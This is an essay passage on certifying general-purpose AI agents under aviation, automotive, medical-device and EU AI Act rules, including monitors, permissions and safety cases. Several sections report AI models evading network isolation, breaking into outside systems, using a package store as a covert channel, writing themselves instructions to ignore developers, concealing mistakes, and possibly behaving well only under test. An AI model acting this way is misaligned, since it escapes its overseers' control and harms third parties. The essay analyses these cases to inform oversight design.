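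These regimes may have changed how products are designed, but that effect is the hardest to prove. Companies do add checks around learned planners, and UpDoc's separate dose calculator is a medical example of the same practice. In cars, though, the checks appear at Level 2 as well as Level 4, and in the US as well as Europe, which suggests that the need to convince somebody of a product's safety matters more than any particular approval rule.

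### A test that could settle it

The comparison of makers can't isolate the effect of the rules. It covers fewer than a dozen companies, which differ in size, sensors, customers and home market, and it relies on what they disclose about their designs. Understanding AI suspects that Wayve and Tesla play down the modules in their systems because investors like the idea of a single network. If so, the table above overstates the differences between the companies' designs.

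A better test would compare the same maker's designs before and after a rule change, and China is about to make such a change. Researchers could record which Chinese systems had a separate rule-based check before the new standard and which have one afterwards. The records would have to start before September 2025, since companies may have begun redesigning when they saw the draft. Researchers would also need a comparison group, such as software the same companies sell in countries without the standard, because designs change for other reasons too.

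Suppose 20% of the systems in each group had such a check in early 2025. By 2028 the share is 60% in China and 50% elsewhere. The estimated effect of the standard would be

(60 − 20) − (50 − 20) = 10 percentage points

and the other 30 points of the Chinese increase would have happened anyway. (The percentages are invented.) Even this could underestimate the effect if a company used its Chinese design everywhere to save money.

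The main obstacle to this test is getting the data. Outsiders rarely know whether a car contains a separate check, let alone how often it overrides the network. Chinese authorities will review makers' documents under the new standard, so they could collect both facts. Publishing the data without company names would be enough for the test.

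## Can a general-purpose agent be certified for an intended purpose?

An authority could certify a general-purpose agent for one declared use if something outside the agent restricts it to that use. The rules for aircraft, cars and medical devices offer no way to certify it for whatever its users might ask it to do, because a safety assessment starts from a description of the job. Even an opaque driving network has such a description because its only job is driving.

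### How the law defines a use

EU law determines a product's intended purpose from the company's own documents. Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines it as the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use given in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Article 2(12) of the Medical Device Regulation defines the term similarly for devices, and adds what the manufacturer specified in its clinical evaluation.

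In US device law, intended use means the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling (21 CFR 801.4). The FDA can infer that intent from a product's design and the way the company distributes it, as well as from its claims. A company's knowledge that doctors use its authorised device for something else doesn't by itself prove intent. But this exception covers products already lawfully on sale as devices, so it may not help a vendor that knows from its logs that hospitals use its general agent to run pumps.

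The counterpart of an intended purpose is the operating domain in cars and, in aircraft, the function that engineers allocate to a system under ARP4754B. US rules for large aircraft require installed equipment to be of a kind and design appropriate to its intended function.

### One agent, three tasks

Suppose a company sells an agent that can book travel, summarise a patient's record and change the settings of an infusion pump. The table lists each task as a separate product. The tolerable failure rates are invented, and the number of tests comes from the 3/λ rule.

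| What the declared use fixes | Booking travel | Summarising a record | Changing pump settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious hazard | A non-refundable ticket for the wrong date | A missing allergy, so the doctor prescribes a dangerous drug | A fatal overdose |
| Users | Any adult customer | Doctors who can open the full record | Trained nurses on named wards |
| Test set | Requests with a known correct booking | Records in which specialists have marked the essential facts | Drug orders and pump states, including alarms and lost connections |
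| Tolerable failure rate | 1 in 200 bookings | 1 in 10,000 summaries | 1 in 10 million changes |
| Tests needed, all without a failure | 600 | 30,000 | 30 million |
| Responsible party | The travel company | The maker of the summary tool | The maker of the pump-control software |

The analysis for travel is short. The agent might pick the wrong date, the wrong passenger or a fare the customer can't afford. Customers catch many of these mistakes on a confirmation page, and most of the rest can be fixed with money.

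For the medical record, analysts would first list the facts that a summary must never omit, such as allergies, current medicines and recent operations. They would then ask whether the doctor could notice an omission. The doctor can open the full record, but the summary is meant to save the doctor from reading it, so the analysts shouldn't rely much on this safeguard.

For the pump, the agent might confuse milligrams with micrograms, change the wrong patient's pump or repeat a command after the connection drops. Thirty million realistic tests would be very hard to run, so a designer would add a separate limit inside the pump. If that limit blocks 999 of every 1,000 dangerous commands, the agent may issue one in every 10,000 changes:

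10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The agent then needs 30,000 tests instead of 30 million. This reduction applies only to doses that the pump can detect as dangerous. The pump would still deliver a dose that is normal for most patients but too high for the one receiving it, so the maker would need another safeguard.

Now suppose the company declares no use and sells the agent for "any task". The analysts can't start the hazard list, because a wrong number could cause a missed flight or a death depending on which tool receives it. They could assume the worst and give the whole agent the pump's grade, much as medical software is given the class of its most dangerous part. That would determine how strict the testing must be, but not what to test.

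A high average score across many tasks doesn't show that an agent is reliable at each one. Suppose a test set has 9,000 bookings, 990 summaries and 10 pump changes, and the agent gets 99.9% of the tasks right. Its ten failures could be all ten pump changes.

Combining the tasks also creates hazards that the separate analyses do not cover. While booking a flight for a patient, the agent might look up the diagnosis and send it to the airline to arrange a wheelchair. This hazard arises only when the same agent can read medical records and contact airlines.

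### Models and systems in the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. A model is the trained network, and it becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. The duties for general-purpose models depend on what the model can do, regardless of what customers use it for, while those for high-risk systems depend mainly on the system's intended purpose.

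The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The AI Act Service Desk, which the European Commission runs to answer questions about the Act, explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems can both apply. It describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines define general-purpose AI models by broad capability, and a model with one defined task, such as weather modelling, is likely to fall outside them, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses the threshold, which is a third of the computing power used to train the original.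 If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company would have to use 10²⁵ on its changes before it became the provider of a new model. A hospital that writes a prompt and connects the agent to a pump uses no computing power for training, although it has changed the possible consequences more than most retraining would.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deals with systems and bears more directly on agents. Under the draft, a vendor couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by leaving a system's intended use unspecified. A system would count as high-risk if the vendor's materials present it as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't help if the advertising promotes the excluded use.

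This settles whether the agent is high-risk, but not how its vendor would comply. The European Commission notes that the intended purpose also matters when assessing whether a high-risk system meets the requirements. A vendor whose agent counts as high-risk because it could screen job applicants, mark exams and assess asylum claims would have to manage the risks of all three. Most vendors would probably exclude those uses instead, and the careful wording the draft requires would push them towards stating what the agent is for.

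The draft would also weaken an incentive to split products. If several AI systems together influence a decision, including agents that work through linked actions, the European Commission would assess them as one system. A company could no longer exempt a sorting module on the grounds that another module does the scoring. It also could not avoid the high-risk class for a listed use just by requiring a person to approve the result, whereas a supervising driver can lower the integrity level of a car's software.

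For regulated products, the declared purpose matters less. An AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even if its maker sells it for another purpose. The European Commission gives the example of software that makes a gas appliance more efficient but could cause a carbon monoxide leak if it failed. By the same reasoning, an agent sold to save nurses time could be a safety component of a pump. But analysts still have to know that the agent will be connected to a pump.

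The draft isn't binding. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

### Who is responsible when the purpose changes?

Article 25 of the AI Act moves the provider's duties to whoever turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. Suppose a vendor sells its agent for office work and clearly excludes medical use, but a hospital connects it to infusion pumps. The hospital has changed the intended purpose, and if the result is a high-risk system, the hospital becomes its provider and must meet the same requirements as a company that built such a system from scratch.

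The hospital would need the vendor's help to do this. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* includes a 2026 amendment that requires the original provider to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. These requirements don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, in which case the hospital would have all the duties but no right under this provision to the information it needs.

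Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on information and technical access. A vendor that has prohibited medical use seems unlikely to sign such an agreement. In practice, the hospital would have to find a vendor that allows medical use, which may be what lawmakers wanted.

Article 25 fits less well when the agent itself changes what it is doing. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's office agent to get a patient ready for transfer, and the agent finds that it can reach the pump over the network and lowers the flow rate. The Article applies to distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties, but none of them decided to use the agent on a pump. A regulator could argue that the hospital changed the purpose by leaving the pump within the agent's reach, but the hospital could answer that it did not know. *Evolving AI Systems under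 the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to discern. In this example, there may be no purpose to discern until after the agent has changed the flow rate.

### Why EASA leaves general AI out

EASA limits its AI guidance to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. It considers artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that could do any intellectual task, beyond what authorities can certify with current methods, though this is not a legal ban. EASA says its 2024 concept paper is not definitive or detailed guidance.

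The exclusion doesn't rule out every product that contains a language model. The concept paper includes such models in the agency's longer-term plans, under hybrid AI, but doesn't yet give guidance for them. EASA's draft third issue also covers operations without a human present, so autonomy isn't the obstacle. Engineers can list what could go wrong with a system that taxis an aircraft without a pilot, because it performs one task, but they can't do this for an assistant that accepts any request from the crew.

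### Certifying each deployment

The most direct approach is to certify each use separately. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, recommends a separate risk assessment for every intended use of a general model. She compares this to aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. She considers it unproductive to insist on first working out how to evaluate a model for every conceivable task.

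This would work for the three tasks above, since each has its own hazards and test set, but every deployment would need reassessment whenever its model is updated. If 1,000 deployments use the same model and its developer updates it four times a year, their operators would face 4,000 reassessments annually. Change plans like the FDA's could reduce the number of new submissions, but someone would still have to run the tests.

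Certification for an intended purpose is also harder when an agent chooses its own tools. Suppose a hospital has certified an agent to summarise records, and one record lacks a recent blood result. The agent might log in to the laboratory's system to look for it, or order a new test. Either action would help with the summary, but the assessment didn't cover them. The hospital can prevent this by giving the agent read-only access to one record at a time and no other tools. It would then be certifying a narrow product that contains a general model, which seems achievable but gives up much of what customers buy an agent for.

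### An operating domain for an agent

Khlaaf also proposes describing each use with an operating domain for AI, an idea borrowed from automated driving. Its five main categories are the field of application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could arise (such as training data or an interface), the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. Assessors go through all the categories, including those that don't look risky, and score each hazard by its probability and severity.

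The field of application has to come first because fixing it reduces the number of combinations an assessor would have to consider, by a rough count, from 816 to 48. Her baseline list has 17 fields, eight kinds of people and six routes (17 × 8 × 6 = 816), and this count leaves out protected characteristics and assets.

Describing an agent's domain doesn't stop it from acting outside that domain. A car can measure rain and hand control back to the driver, but "human health" has no boundary that a sensor could detect. The practical equivalent for an agent is a runtime monitor, software outside the agent that checks each action before it takes effect. It might allow the agent to read flight prices and spend up to €500, and block everything else.

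Such a guard works well for an agent that picks its own tools, if each tool is narrow. With 20 tools, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible five-step plans, but the guard only has to check one action at a time. It works poorly for a web browser or a command line, because one such tool gives access to thousands of services. It can also miss harm from a combination of permitted actions. In the wheelchair example, the guard might separately allow reading the record and writing to the airline.

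The people who define the operating domain can also leave out something important, and that omission can affect all the later evidence. Ryan and McDermid (2024) point out in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that descriptions of an operating domain depend on human understanding of how conditions vary, and then shape everything from data collection to deployment.

### When the environment isn't what the developer thinks

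In September, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests (Anthropic, 2026). The models had been given a false description of their environment. Each was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published in July, attributes this to a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests. The instructions also didn't say which machines were off limits.

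A hazard analysis for these tests would have assumed a closed network, where publishing a malicious software package harms nobody, so analysts could have given it the lowest severity rating. In fact, the package was on the open internet for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Boeing's analysts made a similar mistake with MCAS when they gave it the wrong hazard rating because of a false assumption about pilots.

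The models encountered signs that the network was real, but often discounted them. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. Researchers re-ran Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, from points partway through the incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real. Its behaviour didn't change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so stating the limits clearly can help.

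According to the assessment, one type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The model and the monitor would have failed together, like the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Anthropic reports that its new monitors for blocking actions during operation reliably catch such behaviour.

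These were attack exercises run without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, and the company considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It also believes the incidents would not have happened on a properly isolated network. An assessor should therefore test the network's isolation directly, for example by trying to reach the internet from inside, and shouldn't accept the agent's instructions as evidence that the network is isolated.

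### Foreseeable misuse and capability

Product rules already extend a little beyond the declared use. Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The maker of a record summariser could foresee that a patient's relatives would use it to decide whether to stop a medicine, and add that use to the hazard list.

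The concept of foreseeable misuse can extend an intended purpose but can't replace one. If a company sells an agent for any task, no task counts as misuse, and the list of foreseeable uses is endless. A subgoal that the agent chose for itself also doesn't fit well under misuse, since the user may have followed the instructions exactly. It would be easier to treat such behaviour as a failure, but only if the maker had declared which actions were allowed.

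Regulators could instead look at what a model can do. The AI Act does this for the most powerful general-purpose models, whose developers have extra duties. The AI Act Service Desk notes that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates it as posing a systemic risk. Of the four approaches, this one works best for an agent that picks its own tools and subgoals, because nobody has to predict its choices.

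But a capability test can't show that an agent will set a drug pump safely. A model may be able to calculate any dose correctly and still get one in 1,000 wrong. The harm also depends on what the agent can access. A weak model with access to a pump could kill a patient, which a much stronger model could not do if it could only read flight timetables. Regulators can use capability to decide which developers to watch most closely, but somebody would still have to assess the agent's use with the pump.

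## Could general-purpose agents face similar requirements?

An authority could apply most certification tools to a general-purpose agent without looking inside it. These tools deal with what the agent proposes to do, what it can access, which version is running and what has gone wrong. Outsiders can observe all of this whether the agent is monolithic or modular.

| Tool | Does it need a modular agent? | Main cost |
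|---|---|---|
| A readable plan that someone approves before the agent acts | No, if other software blocks steps outside the plan | Waiting for approval whenever the plan changes |
| A checker for each proposed action | No | False alarms, and a delay at every step |
| Separate permissions for each tool | No, though splitting the agent allows tighter permissions | Tasks the agent can no longer do |
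| Frozen versions, retested after changes | No, though separate parts can mean fewer tests | Slower improvement |
| Incident reports | No | Staff time, and exposure to lawsuits and attackers |

None of these tools makes up for the missing declared use, because somebody still has to decide which actions are dangerous.

### A plan that people can read

An agent that runs on a language model can write out its plan before it starts, even if it has no separate planner. But it can then take steps that aren't in the plan, just as a driving network can display a cyclist and then choose its path without using that detection. The plan becomes a safeguard only if separate software controls the agent's tools and carries out only the approved steps. Any agent can be separated from its tools in this way.

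The delay from requiring approval depends on how often the plan changes. Suppose an agent could finish a job in 20 minutes but revises its plan four times because of what it finds along the way. A person then has to approve five plans, including the original. If each approval takes ten minutes, the job takes 70 minutes. The agent could avoid revisions by writing a vaguer plan, such as "sort out the booking", but then the reviewer would have little to check.

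Reviewers also need the text to be truthful. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased model that wrote instructions to itself in summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI identified 27 such summaries. In another case, models in training aimed to conceal mistakes and invent missing data. The first case is partly encouraging because the instructions were in plain text that a reviewer could read.

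OpenAI now evaluates how easy a model is to monitor, both during training and before release, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese account of the company's safety policy. A model that writes its intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. An authority could ask for the same measurement without requiring a separate planner.

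### Checking actions

OpenAI generally requires staff who use its coding agent, Codex, to run a checker called Auto-Review, which sends risky operations back to the user. In a separate test of new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI itself judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity, whereas an aircraft maker has to justify such ratings to an authority.

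False alarms become a problem when many agents run at once. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematics problem. If each took 100 actions an hour and the checker wrongly flagged one action in 1,000, people would have to handle 1,000 false alarms an hour. A second model could sort the alarms, but it might make the same mistakes as the agents.

A monitor that only detects bad behaviour afterwards slows an agent less but gives weaker protection. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training exercise exploited a flaw in the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company has since built a central control that halts a model's output within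 35 seconds of an order, but an agent that uses one tool a second could still take 35 more actions in that time. An action that nobody can undo, such as a fatal change to a pump's settings, has to be checked before the agent takes it.

### Limiting each tool

Permissions can be applied to any agent, but it is hard to know what a permission allows in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet by going through Artifactory, an internal service that stores software packages. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another also wrote files there, using the service as a message board. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

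An engineer reviewing the permissions one by one might have thought it harmless to let an agent write to a package store. Carmakers have to look for shared resources of this kind when they claim freedom from interference, and agent developers would need to do the same. OpenAI now tests the boundary directly by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of the test environment.

Permissions are also the tool that benefits most from a modular design. In the earlier example, an agent that could both read medical records and contact airlines sent a patient's diagnosis to an airline to arrange a wheelchair. A developer could instead use two agents, which could both run the same opaque model. One would read the record and the other would book the flight, and they would communicate only through a form that has a box for "wheelchair" but none for the diagnosis.

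The form has to be the only channel, though. In one incident that Fried and Sabin describe, collaborating agents were told to use only local files but uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting services so that other agents could retrieve it. Software outside the agents has to enforce the separation, because agents might not follow an instruction to maintain it.

The loss of capability can be large. An agent without internet access can't check today's fares or read a new drug warning. OpenAI trains its most capable models without a live internet connection, so they presumably have to practise searching on stored pages.

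### Freezing versions and reporting incidents

A developer can freeze a monolithic model, test it and release exactly the version that passed. Freezing an agent is harder because its behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and any notes it keeps. Notes like those in the 27 summaries could change what an agent does even if the model stays the same. An authority would therefore have to define which changes create a new version. A change plan like the FDA's could let a developer add another airline's website to a travel-booking agent without a new review, but require one before the agent is given access to a company's bank account.

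Retesting delays good changes as well as bad ones. If a full set of tests took two weeks, customers would wait two weeks for every improvement, including security fixes. The rules would need a faster route for urgent repairs, but developers would then have a reason to call many changes urgent.

Incident reporting slows development the least. The EU already requires it for the most powerful models. According to the law firm BCLP, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. For less severe misbehaviour, OpenAI has set its own targets of publishing simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving other companies will take longer. Meeting these targets would be a clear improvement, because the earliest of the six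 incidents OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 dated from October 2025.

To compare agents' incident rates, an authority would need to know how many hours the agents ran or how many actions they took, as well as how many incidents occurred. Calculating crash rates for cars similarly requires mileage.

### Drexler's bounded services

The idea of building general AI from limited parts is older than today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, including one that develops new services. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Translating a document is a service in this sense, even if the translator knows a great deal about history and engineering.

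Drexler argued that developers can control opaque algorithms from outside by restricting the information and resources that reach them, so he did not require each service to be transparent. He also thought end-to-end training fit his model when used for tasks of limited scope. A bleed detector that runs on a single network would fit the model well.

Companies now sell agents that run on one broad model, and customers buy them because they don't need a separate product for each task. Drexler had thought that broad capabilities were best built by combining well-focused ones, and that fully general agents offered no compelling value. A company can still put a broad model inside a narrow product, as UpDoc did with its insulin software, so Drexler's idea holds up better as a way to deploy models than as a forecast of how developers would build them.

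Drexler also argued that collusion among advanced question-answering systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt. OpenAI's agents exchanged requests and answers through Artifactory, though no one had set up a channel for them. The company could close that channel, which fits his argument, but only after discovering it.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a more demanding programme in which developers of sufficiently dangerous systems would bear the burden of proof, as aircraft makers do. It argues that tests alone can't meet that burden. One of its comparisons is with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

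Their approach has three components. The drug pump from the earlier example can illustrate them.

| Component | What it does | For the pump |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically what an action would cause, including the uncertainty | Equations for how the drug builds up in a patient of a given weight and kidney function |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The chance of a toxic concentration must stay below one in a million |
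| Verifier | Proves that an action or system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the risk | Software that calculates the risk for each proposed flow rate and rejects any above the limit |

The proposed flow rate can come from any source, including a network that nobody understands. Dalrymple and colleagues state that their approach does not depend on how developers produced the core AI. For the pump, their approach could also catch a dose that is within the simple limit described earlier but too high for the particular patient.

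A proof about the world model holds in the real world only where the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee that covers n steps holds with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error probability of one in 10,000 per step, a guarantee covering 1,000 steps would have at least a 90% chance of holding. For 10,000 steps, this minimum falls to 37%. A long task therefore needs either a very accurate world model or fresh checks along the way.

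The specification is a bigger problem for a general agent. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that writing one gets harder as a system works in more open-ended settings. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler substitute, such as "contains no drug doses", may work until a capable system finds harmful advice that the rule permits. Their own specification for a medical diagnosis agent, for example, requires precise diagnoses and effective treatment, which describes the goal but not in terms a verifier could calculate.

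Later work has made some progress on the components. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a vision for future agents that learn a world model and keep it in a form that software can verify. It cites research in which the error of a learned model can be measured. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) found rule-based verifiers generally insufficient by themselves for training its model, so it added verifiers for safety, values and knowledge. Such verifiers can improve a model's behaviour in training, but they don't provide the sort of proof that Dalrymple and colleagues want.

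### Safety cases for frontier AI

A safety case requires an argument backed by evidence, but not a proof. In 2024, papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues applied the idea to frontier AI. The UK's AI Security Institute then built templates based on the Clymer paper. One template is for arguing that a model can't carry out dangerous cyberattacks, and another is for arguing that developers could keep a model under control.

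The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most of these safety cases start when the model is finished. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the argument. They want AI developers to record hazards before training and show how each later decision reduced them. Otherwise a safety case can turn into "paper safety", a document that approves what the company has already decided to do. They also found a template that relies directly on test results to claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the results to the claim.

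The criticism about timing is convincing, but AI developers have a partial answer. Nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour from its training data as well as an engine designer can predict an engine's behaviour from its materials and dimensions. The argument for a model's safety therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished model, even if the developer was careful from the start.

OpenAI now supports part of what the engineers want. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

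OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes four layers of protection: alignment (training the model to behave as intended), isolation, software that blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment to prevent harm. Once staff can use the model with the company's source code and internal messages, isolation provides less protection, so the company has to rely more on the other layers.

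These reviews are more like American carmakers' self-certification than type approval. An internal advisory group can examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but no outside authority has to approve them. But outside scrutiny is growing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

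### What the law requires now

The EU places the most developed duties on providers of general-purpose models. According to the research centre CSET, providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance another way. Medical device makers get similar benefits when they follow a harmonised standard.

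The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers models with systemic risk "and not AI systems", so it doesn't prescribe how a company should build an agent around its model. Signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the market. The law firm Kennedys explains that the provider must be able to show why the remaining systemic risks are acceptable, which is close to requiring a safety case. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

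Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about that summer's break-ins, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*).

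The practical reach of these powers is uncertain. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to the incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The evaluation unit also had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). RDW spent more than 18 months testing one driving system with one main job, so a unit of this size could probably examine only a few general-purpose models in depth.

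California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. TensorFeed describes it as the first of its kind in the US. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. OpenAI has backed further California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors.

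None of these duties requires a particular architecture. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the EU Code, has sections on monitoring after release, outside assessors, updates to reports and who is responsible for which risk. A company could complete all of these sections for a single network that isn't divided into modules.

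The duties also leave out most of what product certification covers. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework, which OpenAI wrote to match the EU and California rules, defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An agent that killed one patient by changing a pump's settings would fall far below that threshold, so the medical device rules would still have to cover the pump.

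### Should the law require an explicit planner?

A law could go further and require every powerful agent to have a separate planner whose output people can inspect. Supporters can point out that a reviewer can stop a bad plan before anyone gets hurt, while a bad result shows up only afterwards. Companies would probably adapt, because approval rules already affect how they design products for large markets. Tesla lowered its maximum speed setting and tightened driver monitoring to win votes in the EU, and UpDoc's clearance relied on a dose calculator with fixed rules. If every developer had to include a planner, none would lose customers to a faster rival without one.

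One objection is that a plan is useful only if someone can define a bad one, and nobody can write a specification that covers everything an agent might do. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal account of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. They add that AI can help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict, and that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision precisely without defining what a pedestrian looks like. This reply works for spending limits, drug concentrations and access to files, but much less well for advice, where the harm depends on what a person does with it.

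Critics can also argue that a learned model may plan internally even if engineers assign planning to a separate component. The official planner could then write a plan that satisfies the reviewer but doesn't determine what the system does. Drexler's answer would be a gate that lets through only approved actions, so that a hidden plan could do harm only through those actions. That answer is good when the permitted actions are few and simple, but weaker for an agent with a command line, which can combine many innocent-looking commands into an attack. Relying on the gate also undermines the case for a mandatory planner, because the gate then provides most of the safety.

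The history of driving software supports a third objection, that the law would freeze an inferior design. A 2020 rule requiring separate modules with readable data between them would probably have ruled out Waymo's current model, whose parts exchange learned codes. Waymo would likely have been left with the small modules it found impossible to maintain. Lawmakers could exempt designs that are equally safe, as the EU does for vehicles under Article 39. But Tesla's experience shows that an exemption can take a long time and still leave a company waiting for permission to sell across the EU.

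Finally, developers might move to countries with looser rules. They can't easily escape a rule that covers everything sold in a market as large as the EU, because their customers would still be there. But training is easier to move, and OpenAI's incidents in July and September happened during testing and training, before any sale. Common rules would help. In a proposal summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. It wants developers to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed limits, starting with a check of how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. A large company may welcome paperwork that smaller rivals can't afford, so OpenAI's support doesn't show that the burden is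 small, but it does count against the idea that any binding rule would drive the leading developers away.

### Architecture or evidence?

Lawmakers could instead tell developers what they have to demonstrate and leave the design to them.

| | Mandate on architecture | Mandate on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What an inspector checks | Whether the agent has the required parts | Whether the evidence supports the safety claim |
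| Skill the inspector needs | Moderate | High |
| How a company could comply without making the agent safer | Call the same network twice and label one call "planner" | Tune the agent to the tests, or write a persuasive but weak argument |
| What happens when a better design appears | Someone has to amend the law or grant an exemption | The developer submits new evidence |
| Advantage for small companies | They know in advance what to build | They can choose a cheap design if they can prove it safe |

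Experience with aircraft, cars and medical devices mostly favours requiring evidence of safety over prescribing how to achieve it. Even DO-178C, the most prescriptive of the standards, lets a developer propose another way of showing safety. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases come from a tradition in which the regulator sets goals and the developer chooses how to meet them. They criticise a proposal to turn safety arguments for AI into hard standards.

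Evidence from tests is harder to trust for general-purpose agents than for brakes because a capable agent, unlike a brake, may notice that it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that testing cannot easily rule out a system that recognises features of the test environment and behaves well only there. A rule based only on tests could therefore approve such an agent.

This is a reason to require a few safeguards outside the agent, whatever its design. A law could require separate software that controls the agent's permissions, keeps a complete log and can stop it quickly. Such software would resemble the runtime monitors in aviation and the independent braking channel in a car. It would still protect people if the agent had performed well only because it recognised the test, and developers could still use one network or many. They would have to produce evidence that the agent can't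 bypass these safeguards, for instance by having their strongest models attack them, as OpenAI does.

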